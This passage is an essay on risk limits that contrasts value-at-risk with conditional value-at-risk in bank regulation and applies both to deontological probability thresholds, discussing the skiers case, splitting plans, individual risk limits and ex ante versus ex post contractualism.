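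Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro showed in 2001 that a rational investor under a VaR limit will often choose to move losses into the worst cases. The investor meets the limit by insuring against moderately bad markets, where protection is cheaper, and leaves the worst markets uncovered. In those markets, the investor loses more than someone with no limit. The heating-oil supplier neglects the coldest winters for the same reason.

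Their result is a theorem about an idealized investor, and the Swiss bank UBS is one of the closest real examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, UBS bought large amounts of the supposedly safest slices of securities made from American mortgages. It insured many of these against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, because past prices suggested this was enough. UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that it had treated these insured positions as fully hedged, so they used up none of the desk's VaR limit. It lost more than $18 billion on American mortgages in 2007. This doesn't prove that the traders chose the positions to get around the limit, but the limit didn't restrict how many they could buy.

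Banks have also manipulated the estimate itself. In January 2012, one office of JPMorgan Chase pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. The office then adopted a new model that cut its own VaR from $132 million to $66 million. It kept adding to trades that eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, as a US Senate investigation reported in 2013. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found more systematic evidence in 2017. After a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR much more often. A measure that accounted for the severity of losses would not fix this, because banks would still be estimating their own risks.

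### Two loans that look riskier together

VaR has another defect, which a simple example brings out. A bank makes two independent loans of $100 million, each with a 4% chance of a default that loses the whole amount. Each loan is at least 95% likely to lose nothing, so each has a 95% VaR of zero. The chance that at least one defaults is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%,

which is above 5%. The pair therefore has a VaR of $100 million, although its two parts have a VaR of zero.

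If the bank lends the whole $200 million to one borrower instead, its VaR falls back to zero. In this example, a VaR limit penalizes the bank for spreading its money over several borrowers, which is long-standing advice in finance. Holton finds what may be the first published VaR calculation in a 1945 example by Dickson Leavens, with ten independent bonds that would each either pay $1,000 or default.

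In 1999, Philippe Artzner and three coauthors proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk, and called a measure that meets all of them coherent. If one position loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk must be at least as high. Adding $1 million in cash must reduce the risk by $1 million, and doubling a position must double its risk. The last condition is subadditivity, which requires that

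risk(X + Y) ≤ risk(X) + risk(Y)

for any two positions X and Y. VaR meets the first three conditions but not subadditivity.

Artzner and his coauthors gave a practical reason for the last condition, subadditivity. Without it, a firm's requirement could be higher than the sum of its parts' requirements, and the firm could lower the total by splitting into separate companies without changing what it owns. Philosophers have made a parallel argument against probability thresholds on wrongdoing. Subadditivity also lets a manager give each desk its own limit and know that the firm's total risk is no more than the sum of those limits.

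The condition about doubling is more doubtful. A bank that doubles a very large position may more than double its risk, because selling it quickly would push down the price. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied therefore proposed weaker conditions in 2002, which still require that spreading risk not increase it.

In practice, the VaR of a combined portfolio is often no greater than the sum of its parts' VaRs. If two independent desks each have normally distributed results with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million, each has a 95% VaR of $16.4 million, and their combined VaR is $23.3 million, well below the sum. The exceptions mostly involve rare, large losses, such as those from defaults and insurance claims. Most moral violations that worry deontologists are also rare and serious.

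### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. For one of the $100 million loans, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which the borrower defaults and another 1% in which nothing goes wrong. The average is

(4 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 80,

or $80 million. For the two loans together, both default in 0.16% of cases, and the other 4.84% of the worst cases have one default each. The average is

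(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2.

| Position | Chance of a loss | 95% VaR ($ million) | CVaR, worst 5% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan of $100 million | 4% | 0 | 80 |
| One loan of $200 million | 4% | 0 | 160 |
| Two independent loans of $100 million | 7.84% | 100 | 103.2 |

The two loans' CVaR is well below the sum of their separate CVaRs, $160 million, so spreading the money now counts as an improvement.

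R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that makes CVaR easy to optimize:

CVaR = the minimum over c of [c + (1/ε) × E(max(L − c, 0))].

One can think of c as a reserve that the bank sets aside, with a penalty of 1/ε, here $20, for every dollar of loss beyond it. Adding a dollar to the reserve costs $1 and saves $20 whenever the loss exceeds the reserve. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a loss is above 5%, so the best reserve is the VaR. For one loan, c is 0 and the formula gives 20 × 4% × 100 = 80. For the pair, c is 100 and the result is 100 + 20 × 0.16% × 100 = 103.2.

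When losses are discrete, as they are here, averaging all losses at or above the VaR can also violate subadditivity. Each loan scores only 4, because its VaR is zero and the average includes every outcome, while the pair scores about 102. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, gave a definition that keeps the measure coherent in such cases.

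CVaR also avoids the main computational problem of chance constraints, because it is convex in the bank's choices whenever the loss is. With a VaR limit of $50 million, the bank may lend $200 million to the first borrower or to the second, but not half to each. With a CVaR limit of $160 million, it may do any of the three. Convexity keeps a solver from getting stuck at an inferior plan. When it works from a sample of outcomes, the solver also no longer needs a yes-or-no variable for each one, and Rockafellar and Uryasev show that linear programming can handle large problems.

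### A safe substitute for a chance constraint

CVaR is never smaller than VaR, because it averages losses that are at least as large. Let Y again be the amount by which a plan overshoots a limit. If

CVaR(Y) ≤ 0,

then the VaR of Y is also at most zero, and the probability of failure is at most ε. Nemirovski and Shapiro, who credit the idea to Rockafellar and Uryasev, call this a conservative approximation. A plan that passes the CVaR test always meets the chance constraint, but some plans that meet the constraint fail the test.

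They reach the same condition in a different way. The probability of failure is the average of a step function, which equals 0 when the plan succeeds and 1 when it fails. The step makes the problem non-convex, so they replace it with a convex curve that never lies below it, and whose average is therefore at least the probability of failure. The tightest curve they consider is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line, and choosing the best slope for that line gives exactly the CVaR condition. This average can still be hard to calculate for a sum of many random quantities, so they also develop a looser approximation with an exponential curve.

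For the heating-oil supplier, the CVaR condition requires enough stock to cover the average demand in the 5% of winters with the highest demand. That takes about 120,630 barrels, compared with 116,450 under the 5% chance constraint. The chance of a shortage falls to about 2%, so the supplier pays for more reliability than the original limit required. The benefit is that the required stock now depends on how severe the worst winters are.

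### The change in the banking rules

The 2008 crisis showed that banks held too little capital to absorb their trading losses. The Basel Committee responded with new rules in January 2016 and revised them in January 2019 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013*, 2026). For banks that use their own models, the rules replace VaR with CVaR, which regulators call expected shortfall.

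The new measure averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes, while the old one, VaR, was the loss exceeded in 1% of outcomes. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly for positions with rare, severe losses. The committee kept VaR for checking the models against results because counting the days on which losses exceed it is simpler than testing an average of rare losses.

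Almost eleven years after the committee adopted the rules, many of the largest banks still don't have to follow them. Canada and Japan have put them into effect. The European Commission postponed them twice, to January 1, 2027, partly because the United States had not acted and European banks might have been at a disadvantage. In June 2026 it adopted three years of relief, including an optional multiplier that offsets increases in banks' capital requirements. The UK plans to introduce the standard formulas in 2027 and the internal-model rules, which contain expected shortfall, in 2028.

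American regulators proposed new bank capital rules in March 2026. ActiveViam's *The Basel endgame*, an analysis by a risk-software company, lists expected shortfall among the parts the proposal keeps. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected the Fed to finalize the rules by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The vote is due on December 10, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

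Expected shortfall may also apply to fewer banks than VaR did. The European Commission notes that very few banks worldwide have so far adopted internal models under the new rules, and the others use standard formulas.

### CVaR as a moral limit

A moral violation that either happens or doesn't is like a single loan. If it counts as a loss of 1 and has probability p, its CVaR is

p / ε, or 1 if p is greater than ε.

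With ε at 5%, a 1% chance of killing someone has a CVaR of 0.2. A CVaR limit of 0.2 forbids exactly the same acts as a probability threshold of 1%, so a deontologist gains nothing by using CVaR instead.

A probability threshold and a CVaR limit differ when violations vary in severity, which was Thomson's difficulty with the log thrown into the highway. Suppose a bruise counts as 1 and a death as 1,000. A 1% threshold on injuries of any kind forbids a 2% chance of a bruise but permits a 0.9% chance of a death. The CVaRs of these risks are 0.4 and 180, so a CVaR limit of 100 permits the risk of a bruise and forbids the risk of a death.

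This solution requires a scale on which a death equals some number of bruises. The scale compares harms with each other but not with benefits, so an act above the limit is still forbidden whatever good it would do. Absolutists who reject even this comparison could give a death infinite severity, but then any chance of killing would have an infinite CVaR, and the Paralysis Problem would return.

If the total chance of any harm is below 5%, the worst 5% of cases contain all of the harm, so CVaR equals the expected harm divided by 5%. Limiting CVaR is then the same as limiting expected harm. The two limits differ only when the chance of some harm is greater than ε (here 5%), as it can be over a long series of acts.

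The 100 acts each have a 0.4% chance of a violation, and severity here is the number of violations. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 33%, and the CVaR, the average number of violations in the worst 5% of cases, is 2.2. If all the acts depend on one unknown fact, the chance of any violation is only 0.4%, but all 100 acts would then be violations, so the CVaR is 8. The independent series is therefore worse by probability but better by CVaR. Someone who thinks a plan goes wrong with its first killing has reason to limit the probability, while someone who cares how many people die has reason to limit CVaR.

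Because CVaR is subadditive, a bank can safely divide a total limit among its desks. If the desks' CVaR limits add up to $1 billion and every desk keeps to its own, the bank's CVaR can't exceed $1 billion, however the desks' losses are related. Researchers in planning have since applied CVaR limits to decisions spread over time. For simple violations, the union bound already gives the same guarantee with ordinary probabilities.

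Subadditivity doesn't cap the total risk if every new act gets the same fixed limit. Suppose each of a bank's loan officers may approve one loan with a CVaR of up to $80 million. One of the $100 million loans passes, but two together already have a CVaR of $103.2 million. A hundred have an expected loss of $400 million, so their CVaR is at least that high. Subadditivity ensures only that it won't exceed the sum of the limits, which is $8 billion. The bank can keep its total down by reducing each officer's limit whenever it hires another, but a moral limit that applies separately to every driver and every trip doesn't set a total to divide among them.

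## The objection from splitting, 1983 to 2010

The bank's two loans are each within the VaR limit but exceed it together, and a very similar problem arises in ethics. If two acts each carry slightly less than the permitted risk of a violation, doing both will usually exceed it. Huemer traces this argument to Von Magnus's *Rights and risks* (1983), an article about safety regulation. The philosopher Alan Gewirth had tried to use each person's right not to be harmed by others to work out which risks are acceptable at work and in consumer products. Von Magnus argued that no simple theory of rights could settle this, though he doubted that a simple utilitarian theory could either.

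In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) lists more than half a dozen authors who have raised related problems. In 1989, for example, Shelly Kagan considered the absolutist's three answers about risk and found none of them satisfactory. The case philosophers now usually discuss appeared in 2006.

### The skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save them only by shooting him dead. Her moral theory tells her to kill a murderous attacker in defense of others, but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, even one who endangers others by accident. She thinks the skier probably knows what he is doing, but he may be oblivious. If the limit on the probability of killing an innocent person is 5% and the chance that he is innocent is 4%, she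 may shoot, and with ten lives at stake she presumably should.

Now suppose a second skier is coming down another path towards ten other people. He also has a 4% chance of being innocent, independent of whether the first skier is innocent. The clash follows in four steps.

1. Shooting skier 1 carries a 4% risk of a violation, which is within the limit, and saves ten people. It is therefore permissible, whether or not she also shoots skier 2.
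2. Shooting skier 2 is permissible for the same reason, whether or not she also shoots skier 1.
3. By the principle of agglomeration, if each of two independent acts is permissible, doing both is permissible. She may therefore shoot both skiers.
4. The probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above the limit. She may therefore not shoot both skiers.

A stricter limit doesn't help. Two independent acts with the same violation probability p produce the clash whenever

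p ≤ t < 2p − p².

With t at 5%, the problem arises for every p from just over 2.5% up to the limit. With 100 skiers instead of two, it would arise for every p from about 0.05% up to the limit. This assumes that the skiers are independent. If they were partners, either both murderous or both oblivious, the risk of shooting both would stay at 4% and the problem would disappear.

The clash is worse if she has a duty to shoot each skier, because she will then do wrong whatever she does, which Jackson and Smith call an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma". If she is only permitted to shoot each one, she can comply with every verdict by shooting one skier and sparing the other. A finite penalty avoids the clash, as it did with the series of 100 acts, because both shots are worth taking whenever one is.

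She might reply that she should judge each shot on its own and ignore the total risk. But suppose she can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a 7.84% risk, which exceeds the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to believe she may kill both men with two bullets but not with one. Some deontologists answer that the single shot still involves two choices, but they then need to explain how to count choices.

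Huemer notes that many absolutists, including Anscombe and Nozick, would not accept the example, because they would not agree that killing an innocent man who threatens others is always wrong. He bases his own version on the ban on punishing innocent people, which is much less controversial.

### Two Rights and Two Wrongs

The principle in the third step needs careful wording, because a simpler version is false. Huemer gives the example of Susan, a bomb-disposal expert who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire. Either cut is fine on its own, but if she makes both, the bomb explodes and kills several people, including her.

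Huemer's principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", allows for this. If A is appropriate whether or not the agent does B, and B is appropriate whether or not the agent does A, then doing both is appropriate. Susan's case doesn't refute the principle, because cutting the red wire is appropriate only if she doesn't cut the blue one. By contrast, after one skier is shot, the other is as likely to be innocent as before and still threatens the same ten people.

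"Appropriate" can mean either permissible or best, so the principle covers duties as well as permissions. Jackson himself had offered counterexamples in 1985 to a related principle, that a duty to do A and a duty to do B add up to a duty to do both. Huemer holds that these do not apply to his version, which requires that each act be right regardless of the other.

Under the counterpart principle, "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right", doing both A and B is inappropriate if each is inappropriate whether or not the agent does the other. A threshold violates this principle when the overriding reason is a reason to do something. Derek Parfit once suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is a change for the worse however many lesser benefits come with it. Suppose a donor who agrees has $20,000. She can give it to the very poor, or she can give $10,000 each to two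 struggling artists who will otherwise give up art. Each artist has a 4% chance of producing a masterpiece with her help, and masterpieces take priority when the chance of producing one is above 5%.

Each gift to an artist is a mistake when considered alone, because the poor would benefit more. But the two gifts together have a 7.84% chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so the donor should support both artists. The objection therefore applies to any theory that ranks one kind of reason above any quantity of some good and uses a threshold to handle risk, even if the theory is not about rights.

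### Counting the whole series

A defender of thresholds can keep Two Rights by treating the skiers more like the wires and applying the limit to everything the bystander does. On this view, once she has shot one skier, shooting the other would take her total risk past 5%. Each shot is permissible only if she does not take the other, so Two Rights does not apply.

Huemer thinks this is plausible for two acts but not for a policy that covers many. Suppose the limit is 5% and courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. This is far more cautious than any real criminal court. A million convictions at that level of risk would still send about 50 innocent people to prison. The probability of at least one wrongful conviction passes 5% at the 1,026th conviction, so a limit on the whole series would require the courts to stop convicting.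 They could stay within the limit over a million convictions only if the risk for each defendant was no more than about 1 in 20 million.

A different jury decides each case, so it also matters whose risks count towards the total. If the total includes other people's acts, a jury has to consider the risks that all other juries have taken, and the standard of proof rises towards certainty as the number of trials grows. Someone could also be forbidden to do something today because a stranger took a risk yesterday.

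If each agent counts only their own risks, the standard of proof depends on who is judging. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict at a 95% probability of guilt, but another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. If the second jury then convicts at exactly 99%, it will need about 99.96% in its next case. Members of the same jury may also need different standards if some have served before. A defendant could reasonably object that these differences have nothing to do with the evidence against him.

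Applying a limit to a series of acts also requires deciding when to measure the risk. Suppose the bystander shoots the first skier and then learns that he was innocent. The probability that her series contains a violation is now 100% whatever she does next, so the limit either forbids everything or no longer guides her. If she counts only future acts, she may shoot the second skier as soon as the first is dead, and the limit restrains only people who plan both shots in advance. Engineers avoid the problem by fixing a risk budget at the start and subtracting the risk of each step from it, but it isn't obvious what the total should be for an ordinary life.

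### Hawley's defense

Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, replied to Jackson and Smith with a two-step rule. The agent first eliminates every option whose violation probability exceeds the limit, then chooses among the rest, for example by maximizing expected utility. Huemer offers the limit on a series as an approximation of this view.

The bystander has four options.

| Option | Risk of killing an innocent skier | People saved |
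|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither skier | 0% | 0 |
| Shoot only skier 1 | 4% | 10 |
| Shoot only skier 2 | 4% | 10 |
| Shoot both | 7.84% | 20 |

The limit eliminates the last option. She should choose one of the two options that save ten people, and it doesn't matter which. If skier 2 threatened 12 people instead of ten, she should shoot him. The contradiction is gone because she has a duty to shoot one of the skiers, but no duty to shoot either one in particular. But ten people die because she may not repeat an act that was right a moment earlier, at the same risk and for the same benefit.

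Lee-Stronach objects that the first step can eliminate everything. He imagines a doctor with an absolute duty not to harm patients, who has to treat 30 people with the same symptoms. Each is 90% likely to respond to drug A and otherwise responds to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. The doctor also has an absolute duty not to give anyone the drug that is more likely to harm them. Lee-Stronach sets the limit at 95%, which is extremely lax. The chance that drug A suits all 30 patients is only

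0.9³⁰ = 4.2%,

so giving it to everyone has a 95.8% chance of harming at least one person. The limit eliminates that option. Giving some or all of the patients drug B breaks the other duty, so nothing is left to choose from, even though anyone who cared about the patients would give all of them drug A.

Hawley could add a fallback that if every option exceeds the limit, the agent should take the one with the lowest violation probability. This gives the right answer for the 30 patients. The operators of the two hydropower reservoirs would also have had to do this under a joint limit of 1%, which no plan could meet. With the fallback, however, whether an act is forbidden depends on what else the agent could do. Jackson and Smith had excluded such theories from their definition of absolutism, because otherwise classical utilitarianism would count as absolutist. It forbids, without exception,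 any act that does less good than an alternative.

Lee-Stronach thinks this definition is too narrow. He argues that few if any real absolutists believe acts are forbidden regardless of the alternatives, and that theories that compare an act with its alternatives could escape the problem. If he is right, Jackson and Smith's argument works against a position that hardly anyone holds. But a theory with the fallback can require an agent to do something that will almost certainly violate a prohibition, which many people attracted to absolutism would find hard to accept.

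### Giving up agglomeration

The remaining option is to reject the principle that combines the two permissions. Rational belief raises a similar puzzle. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all 1,000 will. Many philosophers conclude that someone can be justified in holding each of many beliefs without being justified in believing that they are all true. Jackson and Smith note the resemblance to their own case.

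The parallel is weaker for acts. A person can believe two things separately without believing their conjunction, but she can't shoot each skier without shooting both. If each shot is permissible and the pair is forbidden, a bystander who decides about one shot at a time never has to stop. Afterwards she has done something absolutely forbidden, although she can't say when she did wrong. If each shot is required, she can't avoid wrongdoing even by looking ahead.

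Another way to avoid the clash is to deny that the limit applies to pairs of choices. Tarsney argues that this suits deontology, which already forbids telling one lie to keep oneself from telling five equally serious lies later. If deontologists don't trade violations in one choice against violations in another, they have no reason to add up the risks from different choices. On this view, if each shot is permissible, so is shooting both skiers. The view is consistent and keeps agglomeration, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

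### Dividing a plan on purpose

Without a ceiling on combined risk, people can evade the limit by dividing a project. Suppose a company wants to dig a road tunnel under a village, with an 8% chance of a collapse that kills someone. The limit is 5%, so the company calls the northern and southern halves separate projects, each with a risk of about 4.1%. As in the case of the skiers, two acts within the limit make up a whole that exceeds it. The difference is that the company divided a single plan to get under the limit, whereas nobody arranged the skiers and the bystander has a complete reason for each shot.

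*Two Rights* can distinguish these cases when the pieces are useless alone. Half a tunnel is worth digging only if someone digs the other half, so the northern project is appropriate only if the southern one goes ahead. The company also can't use the benefits of the finished road to justify the risk of the first half while ignoring the risk of the second. A threshold rule can therefore require anyone who counts the benefit of a whole plan to count its whole risk too.

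This isn't enough when each piece has a benefit of its own, as when someone pays a sum in installments. One can then ask whether the agent would have divided the plan the same way without the limit. The bystander would still have fired two shots, since the skiers are on different paths. The company fails this test because it would have dug one tunnel. David Lewis's example of small risks aimed at a single victim also fails if the attacker keeps each risk small only to stay below the limit.

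### How the law treats splitting

Under American law, whether splitting a cash transaction is a crime depends on its purpose. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. Two years later, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at a Reno casino and came back to pay $100,000 of it in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank, buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 at each.

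The banking rules also require a bank to add up a day's cash transactions if it knows they are for the same person. That rule needs no evidence of purpose, but it doesn't apply to someone who uses a different bank each time. The ban on structuring does, because it covers any number of banks and days. Prosecutors could easily show that Ratzlaf meant to avoid the reports, but in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court held that they also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, and overturned his conviction. Congress removed the requirement to prove knowledge later the same year.

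Purpose is harder to prove when the pattern has an innocent explanation. A business that takes in $8,000 a day produces much the same bank records as someone depositing a large sum in pieces. In 2013, the Internal Revenue Service seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited her takings in amounts below $10,000. She said she wasn't hiding anything, and the government dropped the case the next year.

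European environmental law relies less on motives. A 1985 directive requires projects likely to have significant environmental effects to be assessed before they go ahead. Madrid's city council rebuilt the M-30 ring road as a series of sub-projects, and an environmental group challenged the approvals. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that splitting a project can't be a way around the directive. It told the Spanish court to consider whether the works belonged together because of their proximity, similarities and interactions, a test that would also apply to a council that had divided the work for honest administrative reasons.

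The Court had already applied similar reasoning to projects that nobody had divided. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only when it covered more than a fixed area, and many smaller operations together were destroying valuable bogs. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court ruled that Ireland could not set thresholds by size alone, because all projects of a certain type might then escape assessment even if their combined effects were significant.

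Combining effects, as the Court did, works for peat extraction partly because exceeding the threshold only triggers an assessment, after which the authorities may still approve the project. A ban on structuring also lets people deposit as much cash as they like, provided that the bank can report it. A moral threshold, however, forbids the act outright. If we combined everyone's risks in the same way and applied such a threshold to the total, we would have to close the courts and the roads.

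### Which versions the objection defeats

The table applies four versions of a 5% limit to the main cases.

| What the limit covers | Two skiers, 4% each | A million convictions, 1 in 20,000 each | Tunnel with an 8% risk, divided in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each act separately | permits both shots | permits | permits |
| Each act separately, but a divided plan as a whole | permits both shots | permits | forbids |
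| Everything one agent does | permits one shot | permits, unless the state counts as one agent | forbids |
| Everything anyone does | permits one shot at most | forbids | forbids |

Each of these versions is consistent. The contradiction in the skiers' case arises only for someone who applies the limit to each act regardless of the others, applies it again to the combination, and accepts Two Rights. The objection refutes that position and shows that no one could live by the last version in the table. The version that covers everything one agent does avoids the contradiction, but it makes a defendant's verdict depend on his jurors' past cases.

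Counting a divided plan as a whole is the best of the four, because it stops deliberate evasion without requiring the courts to close. It still handles the single-bullet case poorly, and it doesn't ensure that an agent who respects the limit will probably never violate the prohibition. The 100 acts with a 0.4% risk each remain permissible if the agent has a separate reason for each, although together they carry a one-in-three chance of at least one violation. The threshold therefore fails an absolutist who adopted it to make wrongdoing unlikely over a lifetime.

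Huemer concludes that it would be simpler to give prohibitions a large but finite weight, and he doubts that any evidence favors absolutism over this more moderate view. Jackson and Smith argued in 2016 that moderate deontologists face the problem too, if their prohibitions give way only in extreme cases. Another reply, from 2008, would limit the risk each person faces instead of the risk each act carries. This permits both shots because neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of dying innocent.

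## Risk to each person and risk that someone is wronged, from 2008

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) proposed the limit on each person's risk in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, a reply to Jackson and Smith. They suggest that a prohibition on killing innocent people can rest on what an individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object that there is a 4% chance he is innocent. His objection gets no stronger if the bystander also shoots a stranger on another path. There is a 7.84% chance that at least one of the two men is innocent, but neither man faces that risk himself, so neither can object to it.

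Let p₁ to pₙ be the chances that an act wrongs each of n people. An individual limit requires

the largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ t,

while an aggregate limit, in its simplest form, requires

P(the act wrongs at least one person) ≤ t.

Under the individual limit, it no longer matters whether the bystander fires one bullet or two. The courts can also stay open, even after a million convictions, because each defendant's 1-in-20,000 risk of wrongful punishment is far below 5%. Huemer grants that this is some progress, because a criminal justice system is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year but very unlikely to punish any particular innocent person.

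The clash returns when several risks fall on the same person. Suppose a man is on trial for two unrelated crimes, with a 4% chance that he is innocent of each. Under a 5% limit, the court may convict him of either crime, but convicting him of both would give him a 7.84% chance of at least one undeserved punishment. Huemer thinks this may be less troubling than the skiers' case because it comes up less often. A defender can also apply the limit to the total risk one agent imposes on a person, which would stop David Lewis's attacker, who aims a series of small risks at one victim. But if ten factories each impose a 1% risk on the same resident, somebody has to decide which of them must close.

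### War Options

Huemer's main objection to the individual limit uses a case he calls War Options. Joe is a soldier in a just war, in which killing non-combatants violates rights but killing enemy combatants does not. The limit is 10%. Joe can choose among three tactics, each of which is certain to bring peace and prevents far more deaths than it causes.

- **Tactic 1:** Joe shoots the brother of the enemy leader, which will frighten the leader into surrendering. There is a 10.1% chance that the brother is an innocent non-combatant.
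- **Tactic 2:** Joe bombs a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent non-combatants and a 90% chance that all are combatants.
- **Tactic 3:** Joe programs a computer to pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person | Chance of killing an innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
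|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| 2. Bomb the building | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| 3. Destroy a random city | 10% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Almost everyone would rank the first tactic best and the third worst. The individual limit forbids the first and allows the other two. If Joe's only options were shooting the brother and destroying a city, the limit would require him to destroy the city.

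The sharp cut-off explains only part of this. If the brother's chance of being innocent were 9.9%, all three tactics would pass, and the limit would still give Joe no reason to prefer killing one man to killing a million. The verdict depends only on the risk to the most exposed person, so adding people at the same risk never changes it. A stricter limit doesn't help, because with a limit of 0.1%, Joe could program the computer to choose among 1,000 towns.

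Defenders of the limit can reply that, in Huemer's version, good enough consequences *may* justify a risk below it, so Joe can still weigh the expected deaths. That makes the building a better choice than the city, though the brother is still ruled out.

A better answer to the third tactic is that Aboodi and his coauthors meant the threshold for agents who don't know whether an act is of a forbidden type, such as intentionally killing an innocent person. Joe knows that his act is of this type, because the missile will kill a million innocent people and he intends it to. He just doesn't know which million, so a deontologist can apply the prohibition in full. But this answer gives up part of the original idea, because before the computer chooses, no inhabitant of the ten cities can object to more than a 10% risk. It also doesn't cover unintended harm, such as harm from waste dumped in a river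 with a million people downstream.

A defender might add that Joe is not permitted to fire once he knows the target, since everyone in that city then faces certain death. As with the machine that tosses a coin, this reply works only if the computer shows Joe its choice and waits for him to confirm it.

### Before and after the outcome is known

Contractualists have had a closely related dispute. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint counts separately, and many small complaints can't outweigh one big one. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a headache, we should save Ann.

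It is less clear what to compare when nobody knows who will be harmed. An ex post contractualist asks how strong the worst-off person's complaint will be in the outcome. An ex ante contractualist asks how strong each person's complaint is beforehand, discounting a possible harm by its probability. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick (2015), *Contractualism and Social Risk*, which defends the ex ante view.

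Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of being saved unharmed but otherwise doesn't work, so about 1,000 children will die. The ex post view favors the first vaccine because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg.

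Frick selects the second, by considering one child at a time. Suppose full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine gives her 8 for certain, and the second gives her an expected

99.9% × 10 = 9.99.

A doctor with only Ann to think about would give her the second vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so the doctor can tell each child that the choice was in their best interest. Rüger, who rejects this argument, admits that he finds it very seductive.

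The two views differ most when the expected number of deaths is equal. Suppose several vaccines would each protect 100 million people against a deadly disease, but have different side effects. One has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing each person who takes it. Another is certain to kill 100 people whose names are known and is safe for everyone else. The table adds two variants.

| Side effect | Highest risk to any one person | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
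|---|---|---|---|
| Independent one-in-a-million risk for each person | 1 in a million | practically 100% | 100 |
| Kills exactly 100 people with a gene nobody can identify | 1 in a million | 100% | 100 |
| One-in-a-million chance of killing everyone | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| Kills 100 known people | 100% | 100% | 100 |

With the first vaccine, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 60 and 140, and the chance that nobody dies is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Under a finite penalty for each death, all four vaccines are equally bad. An ex post contractualist sees little difference between the first and the last, because someone will die with either one. For an ex ante contractualist, each of the 100 known people has a complaint about the last vaccine that is a million times as strong as anyone's complaint about the first.

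Many people agree with the ex ante verdict here, but that verdict doesn't depend on the death totals being equal. If the last vaccine killed only one known person, a purely ex ante view would still imply choosing the first, even though about 99 more people would die. On a purely ex ante view, the first three vaccines are also equally good, although the third could kill 100 million people at once.

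The ex post view has a different problem. If people are free to drive, some of them will kill pedestrians, and a pedestrian who is killed has a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to stay at home if driving were banned. Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation. She thinks the others work only for a few odd cases and would rule out all action if extended to the ordinary risky conduct that causes nearly all unintended harm, which is the Paralysis Problem again.

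Rüger's main objection to Frick supports the first half of Fried's claim. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, which will disfigure their occupants and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. You must choose, or he will kill everyone. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds tell you to save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected well-being is then

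(25/26) × 10 = 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box, and

(25/26) × 9.5 + (1/26) × 10 = 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

The ex ante view now implies that you should let the villain kill one hostage to spare the other 25 a fairly minor harm. Rüger can't see why opaque boxes should make this difference. Since each hostage is equally likely to be in any box, comparing their prospects amounts to comparing total losses, which are 10 for the death and 12.5 for the disfigurements. Contractualists meant to avoid adding up losses in this way. Rüger concludes that they should amend the ex post view instead.

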